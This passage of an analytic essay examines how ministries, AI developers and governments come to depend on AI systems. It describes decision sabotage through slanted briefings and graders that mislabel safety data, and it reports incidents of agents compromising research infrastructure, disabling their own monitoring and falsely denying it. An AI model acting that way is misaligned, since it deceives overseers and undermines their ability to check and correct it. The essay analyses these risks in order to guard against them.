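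On this account, losing the ability to format a two-page briefing would matter little compared with losing the ability to tell whether it is accurate, because ministers get much of their information about the country from such briefings. A driver whose GPS is wrong will soon notice that the road is not there, but a minister may not notice that a briefing has left out letters from pensioners.

The account also leaves out some kinds of dependence. An official who cannot work without the tool is not situationally disempowered if their decisions are well informed and reflect their own values. But they may still be dependent, and if the vendor tripled its price or made the model worse, they would have little choice but to accept it.

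### From one person to an institution

The low rates in *Who's in Charge?* are weak evidence that a ministry would not come to depend on AI. The grading rules generally treated help with professional emails, reports and presentations as having no action distortion potential, so an official could have Claude write every briefing for a year with little effect on the results.

An institution can have many members who rely on AI without being dependent on it itself. If the ministry's four remaining officials all lost the ability to write briefings, the ministry could still borrow staff from another department or hire back some of its old ones, as Klarna did. An institution can also become dependent because too few people are left, even if they all remain competent.

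Groups lose the protection of independent checking when their members all rely on the same tool. Suppose five officials read the original papers separately, and each has a one-in-five chance of missing a serious problem. All five would miss it only about once in 3,000 times. If they all read the same AI summary instead and it leaves the problem out, they will all miss it.

Competition could also spread individual reliance through an institution. Sharma and colleagues expect people to compete against teams of humans and AI before they compete against AI alone. A team that lets AI make its value judgements may work faster than one that argues about them, and managers may reward the faster team without noticing that its members no longer make these judgements themselves. Gradual disempowerment could begin this way, although Sharma and colleagues' data do not show it happening.

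The ministry could test how much its own officials have come to depend on AI. The Polish centres used AI on some dates and not on others, which let researchers see how well the doctors worked without it. The ministry could choose a few days each month at random, have officials write the briefings without AI, and ask someone who does not know which days those were to compare the briefings with the rest. If the unassisted briefings kept getting worse, the ministry would have a reason to restore training while some officials could still teach the others.

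## How AI developers come to rely on their own systems

AI companies use their models to help build the next ones. The models write code for the systems that train their successors, generate some of the training data and help test the new models. Company leaders then use the test results to decide what to release. In February 2026, Anthropic said it was using Claude Opus 4.6 in research, model training, security and the safeguards on its products, sometimes without a human operator.

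An AI system's developer is the first institution it could capture, because the developer uses each model before anyone else. The developer also gives the model work that affects later models. If a model captured its developer, the effects could spread to customers and governments, because they rely on what the developer tells them about the model.

### How much of the work AI does

Before Anthropic launched its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025, Claude wrote only a few percent of the code added to the company's codebase. By May 2026 it was writing more than 80 percent, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, and a typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality. In a March 2026 poll of 130 people on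 its research teams, the median respondent estimated that Claude Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they could without AI. Anthropic thinks that estimate was also somewhat too high.

Even a true eightfold gain in coding speed would speed up a whole project much less, because time also goes on things like waiting for experiments and deciding what to try next. If coding takes up a third of a project and AI makes only that part eight times faster, the whole project goes about 1.4 times as fast.

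OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August 2026 the company's research organisation was running agents for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. Until June, the agents' total running time had been less than the time people worked. The median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at the prices customers pay. These figures measure how much researchers use agents and not how much the agents achieve, since an agent can spend hours on work that turns out to be useless. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI president says AI is now writing 80% of the company's code* (2026), OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said at a conference that AI writes about 80 percent of the company's code. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that the coding agent Codex has become the main AI tool in every department, including legal and recruiting.

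Heavy use becomes dependence only if the company cannot do without its AI systems, and a few small signs suggest movement in that direction. Several OpenAI teams used to hold office hours to help researchers fix their experiments. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding them. At Anthropic, one employee had not personally written any code for about five months. Another described days when everything breaks and "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". These are anecdotes, but a company promoting its product would have little reason to make up the last one.

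People still make most of the decisions. High-level planning accounts for a minimal share of what OpenAI's coding agents write, and more than half of the agents' successes on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. Anthropic asked models what they would have done next at 129 moments when a researcher had made a poor choice. Mythos Preview's suggestion was better than what the researcher did 64 percent of the time. But at 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models did better only about 20 percent of the time. Another Claude model judged both comparisons.

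### From reliance to influence over a release

Anthropic already delegates some safety research to Claude. In April 2026 it published a project in which Claude agents studied whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The agents tried to close the gap between how well the weak model did alone and how well the strong model did when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 percent of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97 percent in a combined 800 hours, with about $18,000 of computing. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-size models.

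Work like this gives a model a way to gain influence. Its output affects safety results, which affect the company's release decisions, and the model the company releases then helps build and test the next one.

Suppose a company tests a new model on 10,000 prompts and will release it only if it gives no more than 10 dangerous answers. The model gives 12. An older model grades the answers and misses one dangerous answer in four, so it reports 9, and the company releases the new model. If a person rechecked 500 randomly chosen answers, the chance of finding even one of the 3 missed answers would be only about one in seven. The new model then grades its successor, and if it learned from the old grader's labels, it may have learned to miss the same kind of answer.

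The company would do better to mix in 40 answers that people already know are dangerous. A grader that misses one in four would miss about ten of them, and someone would notice.

A grader could make such errors by accident or because of what the labels will be used for. In experiments by Lynch and colleagues, Claude models mislabelled transcripts more often when an honest label would have trained away behaviour they seemed to favour. An auditing agent showed the same pattern when the researchers asked it for a label.

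Four of the eight routes to catastrophe that Anthropic considers involve safety research or the building of future models. In its February report, the company said that harm could come from a model that pursued a dangerous goal persistently, from one that did so occasionally, or from "more innocent mistakes" in high-stakes situations. According to Mowshowitz, the August report leaves out honest mistakes. That makes sense in an assessment of misalignment, but it excludes errors like the grader's in the example, which would mislead the company's leaders whatever their cause.

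In February Anthropic also described two extremes. Serious sabotage would be very unlikely if models could not reliably do complex technical work and people reviewed everything closely. It would be "highly plausible" if models routinely did significant technical work with very little oversight, depending on the models' goals and how well the company monitored them. Developers have since moved towards the second extreme. Anthropic says human code review has become a bottleneck, which suggests that some code still waits for a reviewer instead of being merged unread. Claude now also reviews each proposed change before it is merged. The company estimates that such reviews would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website claude.ai. But when Claude reviews code it wrote, it may miss the same problems it missed while writing.

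Anthropic also uses a Claude judge to measure how often Claude Code succeeds at Anthropic employees' tasks. On the most open-ended tasks, the success rate reached 76 percent in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. The judge may well be accurate, but part of the evidence about how far to trust Claude now comes from Claude. This is a small-scale example of the scenarios' fourth premise.

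Other evidence is getting weaker. Anthropic said in August that it had become less confident in its assessment of its models' abilities because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Staff surveys are a poor substitute for such tests. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* concluded that the survey in Anthropic's February report provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because the sample was small and people find it hard to judge how much AI speeds them up.

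A model's contribution can also make a safety assessment more critical. Anthropic's August report includes Claude's review of it. According to Mowshowitz, the review included a concern that the alignment tests might have become less informative because the company knew in advance what it would measure. A model seeking a favourable verdict would have had some reason to omit this concern, although including one such criticism could also make the rest of the review more believable.

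Agents have already damaged parts of this process. On 20 July 2026, OpenAI shut down a service it used for training after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. Mowshowitz thinks most of the harm, including the damage to training, was incidental to whatever the agents were trying to do. In October, OpenAI disclosed that two agents had weakened its safety monitoring after taking routine coding instructions as permission, and that one of them had then falsely denied it (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026). OpenAI suggested that this might be "benign" over-persistence, but said it did not yet have a satisfying explanation.

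These incidents show that agents can interfere with the training and monitoring a developer relies on. Showing that a model had influenced a release would also require evidence that the model caused a wrong safety result and that the developer would otherwise have decided differently.

### The removal and return of GPT-4o

A model can also affect its developer's decisions through customers. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Users protested, and OpenAI restored the model for paying subscribers. Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* (2026) reports that the company reversed its decision within 24 hours because so many paying customers had asked it to. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) reports that some people had become attached to GPT-4o.

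OpenAI (2026) later said it brought GPT-4o back because some subscribers had needed more time to move work such as creative brainstorming to another model, and had also preferred GPT-4o's conversational style. A few months' notice could solve the first problem, but a person who misses the way a model talks may miss it just as much after six months.

OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, two weeks after announcing the decision. Only 0.1 percent of users still chose it on any given day, and OpenAI thought its newer models were good enough to replace it. That figure may understate how attached users were to GPT-4o. People with free accounts could not choose the model, so if the figure counts them, the share among users who could choose it was higher. Even 0.1 percent amounts to 100,000 people for every 100 million daily users.

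Attachment to GPT-4o led OpenAI to change a decision within a day, and the change lasted about six months. This did not make the company dependent on the model. OpenAI kept GPT-5, continued to develop new models, and retired GPT-4o when few people were using it.

OpenAI says it brought GPT-4o back because customers asked for it, which could have happened without the model aiming at anything. Training on approval could have made the model likeable, just as it made the April 2025 version absurdly flattering, and people who liked it had their own reasons to complain. Showing that GPT-4o was steering users would require evidence from its conversations. For example, researchers could check whether it encouraged users to protest its own removal more than the removal of another company's chatbot. Finding that it agreed with upset users that it should stay would not be enough, because a flattering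 model agrees with most things.

### Decisions to withhold models

Developers can still refuse to release a model, even when it would probably make money. In April 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Mythos Preview was too dangerous to release to the public, according to Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules*. Anthropic later released another model in two forms. The one for general use, Claude Fable 5, has extra safeguards that block risky tasks in fields such as biology and cybersecurity.

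In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported that the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. This is good evidence that models do not already control what OpenAI releases, because the company accepted a delay over a safety result. The delay was fairly short, as OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, but that may be enough if the newer model really is better. However, the decision shows only that OpenAI will act on a problem its tests have found, not whether the tests would find a problem that an AI grader had missed.

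After its models hacked Hugging Face, OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, while it strengthened its security and monitoring. This resembles the test in which the ministry switches off its tool on a Monday, but it shows only that OpenAI could stop training new models for a while. To find out whether its researchers could still work without the models they already had, the company would have to take away their coding agents.

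Anthropic's unreleased Model 2 is a less clear case of restraint. Axios reports that the company has no plans to release it, but Anthropic describes it as one of many exploratory versions that it never intended to release. Mowshowitz suggests several good reasons for keeping it internal. It might be specialised for the company's own work, too dangerous to release, or useful to competitors.

Anthropic's staff use Model 2 "heavily" for coding, agentic work and generating data. According to Mowshowitz, it scored 62.8 percent on a test of how well models could substitute for the company's researchers, compared with 50.3 percent for Mythos 5. Withholding a model protects the public from people who would misuse it, but does little to reduce the developer's own reliance, and may increase it if the withheld model is the one best suited to the developer's work.

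### Competition and revenue

Many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their companies' strongest internal models can be safely released, Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Employees also feared executives would choose profits over safety, and several thought executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were.

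These sources were anonymous, and worried people may be more willing than others to talk to a reporter. Their fear about executives is also a prediction, and the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra counts against it. But few outsiders have seen the models that worry them. OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might hold back even at a cost. It said it had already delayed the first stage of a recent model's training to improve security.

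If executives did put profits first, a model wouldn't have to manipulate them into relying on it. Suppose two companies are equally advanced and AI agents make research at each 1.5 times as fast. If one company gives up its agents for a year, it does only as much research as its rival does in eight months, so it falls four months behind. Anthropic estimates that the length of the tasks models can reliably complete doubles about every four months. The cautious company might end the year with models that can handle tasks only half as long as its rival's can. Executives could understand the danger of relying on agents and still decide to keep them.

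Anthropic says that slowing down would probably be good if it gave people more time to prepare, but that everyone could be less safe if the least cautious companies used the time to catch up. It expects it would slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. That is a reasonable position for one company, but if every company takes it, they may all continue until someone builds a way to verify that the others have slowed down.

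Customers add to the pressure. The people who got GPT-4o restored were paying for it, and a company that sells access to its models loses money when it withdraws one that people like. Expensive hardware has a similar effect. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on a model called Astra because early evidence suggested that it might have critical hacking abilities. In the following week, the computing power used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59 percent, while the amount used for other models rose by 17 percent. That increase offset about 85 percent of the fall, so the restriction mainly shifted training to other models rather than reducing it.

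Mills describes a proposal to keep the strongest models inside the companies, which could sell products based on the models' work in science, mathematics and business. This could reduce misuse by outsiders while still letting the companies earn money from the models. It would also make the developers the main users of their most capable systems. Customers would see only the finished products, and outside evaluators could examine the models only if the companies gave them access.

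## How an AI system could shape government decisions

Governments buy many of the same models as everyone else, but their decisions can affect whole countries. In its February 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic considered how a model might sabotage a powerful organisation and so make a later catastrophe more likely. It thought that AI developers' own use of models posed the largest risk, and that governments accounted for a large majority of the remaining risk.

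Its main concern about governments is decision sabotage, in which a model that can shape much of the information reaching important decision-makers uses that position to influence government actions in ways that "further its affordances or its other idiosyncratic interests". Affordances are means of acting, such as access to a database.

An AI system could mislead a government without lying, through what it leaves out of briefings and how much space it gives the rest. Suppose a ministry's AI briefing tool reads forty papers, including an audit that criticises AI tools in another department. It leaves the audit out of the minister's two-page briefing, which is easy to defend because it also leaves out thirty other papers. The following week, it gives a rival vendor's proposal one line and its own vendor's proposal a paragraph. After a year of such briefings, the minister overestimates how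 well AI tools have worked, but nobody can point to a briefing that was plainly wrong.

Anthropic rates this route as "high frequency" and "moderate complexity". "High frequency" means that a model would have to act many times to succeed, because one slanted briefing rarely decides anything important. It is not an estimate of how often models do this. A model trying to copy itself to an outside server, by contrast, would at first need only a few very suspicious actions. The need for repetition is partly reassuring, since an occasional lapse would not be enough and every attempt is another chance to catch the model. The complexity is only moderate, presumably because a briefing tool already has to choose what to include.

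### Three reasons for thinking the risk is low

Anthropic's main argument against this risk is that Claude Opus 4.6 appears to have no consistent tendency to sabotage government decisions. It rates this as a strong mitigating factor and considers it largely sufficient to rule out the risk, because a model without a lasting goal would be unlikely to keep slanting its advice across many contexts. Anthropic's audit found no coherent goals of sabotage, and a few "very lightweight assessments" suggested that the model would not behave very differently when managing information for a government.

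Anthropic makes an exception for backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that an adversary trains into a model to appear only in certain circumstances. For example, a foreign state might want a model to give honest advice except when asked about a particular border. Anthropic has seen no successful attack of this kind and thinks one is unlikely to work. But it knows too little about how governments use its models to run realistic enough tests, so it is not confident that it would catch such an attack.

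The second factor is that governments give AI models less access than Anthropic does. Governments tend to adopt new technology cautiously, especially in legislatures and other high-level bodies, and AI models are not known for being highly reliable. Anthropic rates this factor as moderate, and improvements in the models alone could weaken it.

The third factor is monitoring, which Anthropic rates as weak because it can see much less of what its models do in a ministry than on its own computers. Anthropic still thinks a government would have a fairly good chance of noticing steps towards catastrophe, either in the model's written reasoning or through clumsy or inexplicable recommendations. Neither sign would help much with the forty papers, because the minister reads the summary rather than the reasoning, and the recommendations look sensible.

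So the argument relies mostly on the model's apparent lack of a motive. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on the same model accepts that a misaligned model could in principle act only in ways that would go unnoticed for many months. The report considers this very unlikely at current capability levels, because Anthropic would expect to see less successful attempts first.

A model could also slant its advice without any plan, through a bias towards recommending AI. Anthropic found a mild example in a variant of Claude Opus that it trained to refuse fewer requests and uses mainly for safety testing. This variant showed slightly more self-serving bias, for instance when recommending AI systems to users, which sometimes led it to make somewhat misleading statements. Such a bias might not count as decision sabotage, because it need not serve any goal of the model's.

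### How the ratings changed

Anthropic (2025) had assessed the same route for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4, in a pilot report that it finished in October 2025.

| | October 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency of action needed | High | High |
| Complexity | Moderate | Moderate |
| No consistent tendency to sabotage | Strong | Strong |
| Limited access within governments | Strong | Moderate |
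| Monitoring | Moderate | Weak |

Anthropic became less confident in two of the three factors within four months. Its explanations hardly changed, and the one for monitoring is almost word for word the same. Governments may have begun to use Claude more, or Anthropic may have judged the same facts more strictly.

It also lowered its estimate of how persistent a saboteur would have to be. In October it expected that a model would need to choose strategically what to show people "at nearly every applicable opportunity", but in February it wrote only of "many interactions". If fewer slanted briefings are enough, a less consistent model could succeed, and a government would have fewer chances to notice.

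In April 2026, Anthropic left governments out of its assessment of Claude Mythos Preview. It reasoned that giving the model to only a small group of outside customers had reduced the risks from outside use enough to exclude those risks from the assessment.

The August 2026 *Risk Report* lists this route again, as "Undermining decisions within major governments". Anthropic argues there that catastrophic harm from outside use is less likely than harm from its own use, and "somewhat likely to be mitigated". It calls most kinds of harm from its own use "likely to be mitigated". According to *making sense of the misalignment risk model in the anthropic*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Anthropic reasons that outside customers use the models less, and more conservatively, than it does. Mowshowitz objects that ruling out the eight routes Anthropic lists does not rule out all others.

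### What governments already do with AI

The October and February reports both include a table of assumptions that, if false, would call their conclusions into doubt. One is that no major government relies heavily on Claude in a way that would let Claude heavily influence high-stakes decisions. In October, a credible report of such use would have been enough to reopen the question. By February, Anthropic itself had to "gain credible evidence" of it. Under either wording, the evidence could concern another company's language model, as long as the government also used Claude.

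Some of the best-known examples of AI in government are announcements. In April 2025 the United Arab Emirates announced plans to have AI help draft and revise its laws. That September Edi Rama, the prime minister of Albania, presented an AI system called Diella as the minister who would make public procurement free of corruption. Diella had started the year as an assistant that helped citizens find documents on a government website. A presidential decree then made Rama responsible for Diella's creation and operation, so a human politician remained accountable. A title is poor evidence of influence, and an official who quietly uses a chatbot to rank bids might give AI more power over procurement than a ministerial title does.

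In 2025 the UK government tested a tool called Consult on more than 2,000 responses to a Scottish consultation about cosmetic procedures such as lip fillers. The tool sorted the responses into themes, and the government reported that the tool's results were nearly identical to those of officials. Officials checked the work in the trial, but they would save much less time if they always did so.

ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the US Department of Transportation planned to draft regulations with Google's Gemini and had already used AI on an unpublished aviation rule. The department's top lawyer told colleagues, "We want good enough." A model that drafts rules has some influence even when officials make every decision, because people often edit the text in front of them instead of asking what it leaves out.

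Other uses are already routine. Ulf Kristersson, then Sweden's prime minister, said in August 2025 that he often asked ChatGPT and the French chatbot Le Chat for a second opinion. The following month, the British MP Tom Tugendhat mocked colleagues for opening their speeches with "I rise to speak", an Americanism he blamed on ChatGPT. His joke is weak evidence of how many speeches AI writes, but MPs could start using it for speeches without anyone approving a policy.

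The most serious routine use is in defence and intelligence. When Anthropic announced its Claude Gov models in June 2025, it said agencies at the highest level of US national security were already using them. In February 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that the US military had used Claude in the operation to capture the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. The report did not establish what Claude contributed, so it does not show that Claude heavily influenced the decision.

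Government workers can also adopt a model without telling its developer. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes surveillance operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026), Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said that individual government employees or contractors were automating work that had once required teams of analysts. They were using ordinary Claude models rather than the most powerful ones. Klein thought AI was making surveillance cheaper without fundamentally changing whom governments targeted, so the employees and contractors were still giving the orders. But the cases count against the idea that official caution will keep AI out of sensitive work.

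Anthropic's assumption therefore looks reasonable for cabinets and parliaments in early 2026, but much less so for armed forces and intelligence agencies. Anthropic is also least likely to get credible evidence that the assumption has failed when the work is secret. The same weakness affects another item in its table, under which Anthropic would reconsider its argument if a new model were working in a sensitive setting where fewer than 25 technical staff could meaningfully see its behaviour. A small classified project could easily meet that description.

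Anthropic tested the main Claude Gov model, a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 with light extra training to make it refuse less in classified work. The model cooperated more with requests that would normally count as misuse, sometimes beyond what Anthropic had intended. Measures of deception and sabotage showed little or no change. That last result is mildly reassuring about the model's aims, but it comes from simulated conversations rather than classified use.

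### Gradual adoption and automation bias

The security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders explain in *AI Will Write Complex Laws* (2025) that a government may begin to rely on AI without anyone noticing. A single legislator or assistant can start using a model to draft a bill, and the legislature does not need to change its procedures. In 2023 the city council of Porto Alegre in Brazil unanimously passed an ordinance about water meters before learning that ChatGPT had written it.

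If adoption happens this way, asking governments whether they rely on AI will produce misleading answers. A ministry might truthfully say that no AI system makes decisions, while one official uses a chatbot to shorten the papers, another to compare the options and a third to draft the minister's reply. Each may assume that the others have read the full papers.

An AI system's influence on government decisions depends partly on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice without adequately checking it. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024) reports an experiment in which 9,000 adults in nine countries identified aircraft with help from a human or an AI adviser. People with the least experience of AI were slightly reluctant to follow it. Those who knew a little were most prone to automation bias, which levelled off among people who knew more. A short training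 course could therefore make some officials trust AI too much.

Officials do not always defer to machines. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands, one of them with 1,345 civil servants. Participants were no more likely to follow an algorithm's prediction than the same prediction from a human expert. The experiment with civil servants took place shortly after a scandal over childcare benefits, in which the authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm, so those officials may have been unusually wary of algorithms.

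These experiments tested single judgements, whereas the minister has received useful briefings for three years. Automation bias also concerns advice that people could question, but the minister would see nothing suspicious that might prompt a check for the missing audit.

### A two-point push

Suppose ministers across a government make 1,000 close decisions a year, each between two options, and without AI would choose each option about half the time. If an AI briefing tool raised the share going to one option from 50 to 52 percent, it would change 20 decisions a year. Persuasion experiments with ordinary people have found larger shifts.

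Nobody would notice this from one year's results. If ministers tossed a coin for each of the 1,000 decisions, the number of heads would typically differ from 500 by about 16, so a count of 520 would not look strange.

To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the shift, researchers would have to compare about 10,000 decisions made with the tool with 10,000 made without it. A standard approximation for the size of each group is 16 × p(1 − p) ÷ d², where p is the usual share choosing the option and d is the difference to be detected. Here that is 16 × 0.25 ÷ 0.02². This government would need ten years of decisions with the tool and ten without, and over that time there would be elections, new ministers and many new versions of the model.

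Testing the tool directly is far quicker. Testers can write pairs of cases that differ only in whether a certain option would bring the tool's vendor more work. Suppose this difference moves the tool's recommendation towards the vendor's interest in 3 percent of pairs and away from it in 1 percent. The net slant is again two points, but about 800 pairs would give the same 80 percent chance of finding it. Testers could run thousands of pairs in a day.

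The slant in the tool's recommendations would probably be larger than its effect on ministers' decisions, and therefore easier to detect. If ministers followed the tool in only half of the close cases, a four-point slant in its recommendations would be needed to shift their decisions by two points.

Random testing could still miss a bias that affects only one rare kind of decision. If that kind came up once in a thousand cases, a random set of 800 pairs would contain it less than once on average. Testers should write many extra cases about contracts, audits and staffing, where the vendor or a self-interested model would have most to gain. They should also check which facts the tool leaves out, because it could rank options fairly based on an unfair summary.

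A model might also behave better because it recognises a test. Claude Gov mentions possible tests less often than the ordinary version of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic attributes this to training Claude Gov to refuse less, since models often mention tests while refusing. It expects a similarly trained variant to recognise tests about as often as before that training. Testers could therefore infer little from such a variant not mentioning a test, and would do better to use real papers from past decisions, with the names and dates changed.

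The paired tests could reveal a slant, but not whether it came from the model's training, the vendor's instructions or an adversary's backdoor. To find out, the ministry could change one suspected cause at a time, as Lynch and colleagues did with their AI judges. For example, it could remove the vendor's instructions and repeat the tests.

### The Pentagon and its supplier

The largest public dispute about an AI supplier's power over a government concerned the company, not any aims of its model. Anthropic wanted assurances that the US Department of Defense would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, but the department refused any restrictions. Anthropic's proposed terms would have kept a human in the "kill chain", the sequence of decisions before a lethal strike, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic-Pentagon Fight Raises AI Threat to Democracy’s Safeguard*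 (2026).

In late February 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Pentagon moved to designate the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic challenged this in two courts. In August a federal court in California found one designation to be unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. The Next Web reported in October that Anthropic had asked the full court to rehear the case. The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

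The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. A company can decide what its model refuses to do, change later versions or stop supplying them. Anthropic told the California court that it could not alter or switch off Claude once the military was running it on classified networks, but it still influences the model before then, through training.

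The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon began with limits that Anthropic openly asked for in contract talks, and it did not depend on Claude having goals of its own. Decision sabotage, by contrast, would be secret and would serve the model's own ends. The two problems also need different remedies. The Pentagon could escape Anthropic's limits by changing supplier, but that would not remove a slant that the next company's model shared. Paired tests might find such a slant, but they could not stop a company from withdrawing its product.

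Many people will also see a supplier's limits on how governments use its AI as a protection. A supplier that refuses to help with mass surveillance restricts the government but may leave citizens freer. If it accepts every lawful order, citizens must rely on the law and officials for that protection, which matters particularly to people who fear AI-enabled coups. But the power to refuse would also let a less scrupulous company favour its own interests.

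The dispute also roughly shows how dependent the Pentagon was on Anthropic. Trump allowed it six months to phase out the company's products. Within hours of the order, according to the Wall Street Journal, US forces used Claude during strikes on Iran, including to assess intelligence and identify targets. The Pentagon evidently could not replace Claude overnight, or at least did not want to during a military operation. But OpenAI almost immediately announced an agreement to supply the Pentagon's classified networks. A rich government that can replace a company within months is not dependent on it, though replacing all such companies at once would be much harder.

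### Safeguards for official use

Using several suppliers would protect a government best against pressure from any one of them. It would also help reveal omissions, but only if the suppliers' models made different mistakes. Suppose each of two tools leaves out one important paper in ten. If they do so independently, both will miss the same paper about one time in a hundred. If half of each tool's omissions have the same cause, both will miss it about one time in twenty. A ministry should therefore test whether two products make different mistakes, especially if both vendors use the same underlying model.

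Records make it possible to investigate a bad decision later. For each briefing, the ministry could keep the papers the tool received, its instructions, the model version, the full output and the minister's choice. If it kept only the briefing, investigators couldn't find omissions, because an audit left out of the briefing would also be missing from the record. The ministry should hold these records itself, since the vendor has an interest in what they show. If the work is secret, the ministry will also need its own cleared staff to examine them, because Anthropic rates its own ability to monitor outside use as weak.

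Officials could also rerun the tool on the old papers in these records after each update. The contract would have to let the ministry keep the earlier version until officials have compared the results, and require the vendor to give notice before changing or withdrawing a model.

A ministry still needs people who can recognise a bad briefing. If officials regularly write some briefings without AI to test their skills, the minister could receive these alongside the versions prepared with AI, with a note of any important fact that appears in only one. The minister would then have some information that the AI has not filtered, and the ministry could keep working during an outage or a dispute with its AI supplier.

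The ministry would need more than its four remaining officials for this, and in most weeks they would find that the tool had done a good job. A finance department looking for savings would probably cut their posts first. Before it signs the next contract, the ministry should therefore decide how many people it needs to brief the minister without the tool and protect those posts in its budget.

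## Whether AI is leading people to merge with machines

In the popular version of the claim, people eventually become cyborgs. In the strict sense, a cyborg is a person with a machine implanted in the body. Manfred Clynes and Nathan Kline coined the word in 1960 for astronauts with built-in devices that would help them survive in space. People with pacemakers are cyborgs in this sense, and few people find pacemakers alarming. In the loose sense, a cyborg is anyone who relies closely and constantly on a machine.

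The two senses of merging apply to very different numbers of people. Neuralink, the best-known maker of brain implants, has put them into just over 30 people, or roughly one for every 20 million people who use the leading AI systems each week. Anyone who argues that AI use is leading to implants has to explain how people would go from using these systems to getting an implant.

### When a tool becomes part of someone's thinking

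The loose sense of merging may be more than a figure of speech. In *The extended mind*, the philosophers Clark and Chalmers (1998) argue that a tool outside the body can be part of a person's mind. One of their examples is the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Rotating a shape in one's head takes about a second, while rotating it with a button takes about a third of that. Players often press the button to find out whether the shape fits. Clark and Chalmers then imagine a player whose brain implant rotates shapes as fast as the button does. If the implant's work counts as thinking, they see no good reason to exclude the button's, since the main difference is that the implant is inside the skull and the button is outside it.

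Clark and Chalmers' best-known example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he learns in a notebook. To visit a museum on 53rd Street, Otto looks up the address in his notebook, while Inga, who has a normal memory, recalls it. Most people would say Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street before she recalled the address. Clark and Chalmers say Otto also believed it before he opened the notebook.

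Clark and Chalmers give four reasons for counting Otto's notebook as part of his mind. He rarely acts without consulting it when it is relevant, he can get at it easily, he automatically accepts what he finds in it, and he consciously accepted the information when he wrote it down. They are less sure that the last of these is necessary. In 1998 they thought the internet would usually fail this test, unless someone was unusually reliant on computers, good at using them and trusting.

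The minister who nearly always takes the top option in the AI tool's morning briefing is fairly close to Otto's case. But the briefing contains things the minister never knew, so it is more like an adviser than a notebook. An assistant that kept the minister's own notes would be closer. If the minister asked it what they had decided about flood pumps last year, and why, they would probably treat the answer as a memory.

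People check such a tool less than they check ordinary advice, so influence over it matters more. People can ask whether an adviser is competent or has something to gain. Otto does not ask this about his notebook, just as Inga does not ask it about her memory. If somebody changed "53rd" to "51st", he would walk to the wrong street without anyone having to persuade him. Clark and Chalmers leave open whether Otto would then believe the new address, but they suggest that interfering with someone's environment may sometimes be as morally serious as interfering with the person.

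Other philosophers, including Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa, object that a close connection to a process does not make something part of it. On their view, Otto's notebook is a very useful aid to his bad memory, but not part of his mind. The dispute makes little difference here, because Otto ends up on 51st Street whichever side is right. How much a machine can influence someone depends less on where it is than on the information it provides and whether they check it. For example, a phone can supply many of its owner's beliefs, whereas a brain implant may supply none.

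### Who proposed merging, and why

The computing pioneer J. C. R. Licklider hoped in "Man-Computer Symbiosis" (1960) that human brains and computers would soon work together very closely. He had screens and keyboards in mind rather than surgery. He accepted that the partnership might not last, because machines might eventually think better alone. The inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted a physical merger in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), in which microscopic robots in the brain would extend its abilities. He mainly wanted to overcome the limits of biology.

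Elon Musk gave a more defensive reason in 2016. He warned that people might become like house cats to a much more intelligent AI, and suggested adding a digital layer to the brain so that they could keep up. He founded Neuralink the same year.

Sam Altman made a similar argument in a 2017 blog post, "The Merge". Torres (2026), in *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun*, quotes his warning that humanity could be "the biological bootloader for digital intelligence" and then fade away. A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer's main one. Altman wrote that the alternative was to work out what a successful merge would look like. He thought the merge had already begun with phones and social media, and that it could continue through electrodes in the brain or close friendships with chatbots, so his post covers both senses of "cyborg".

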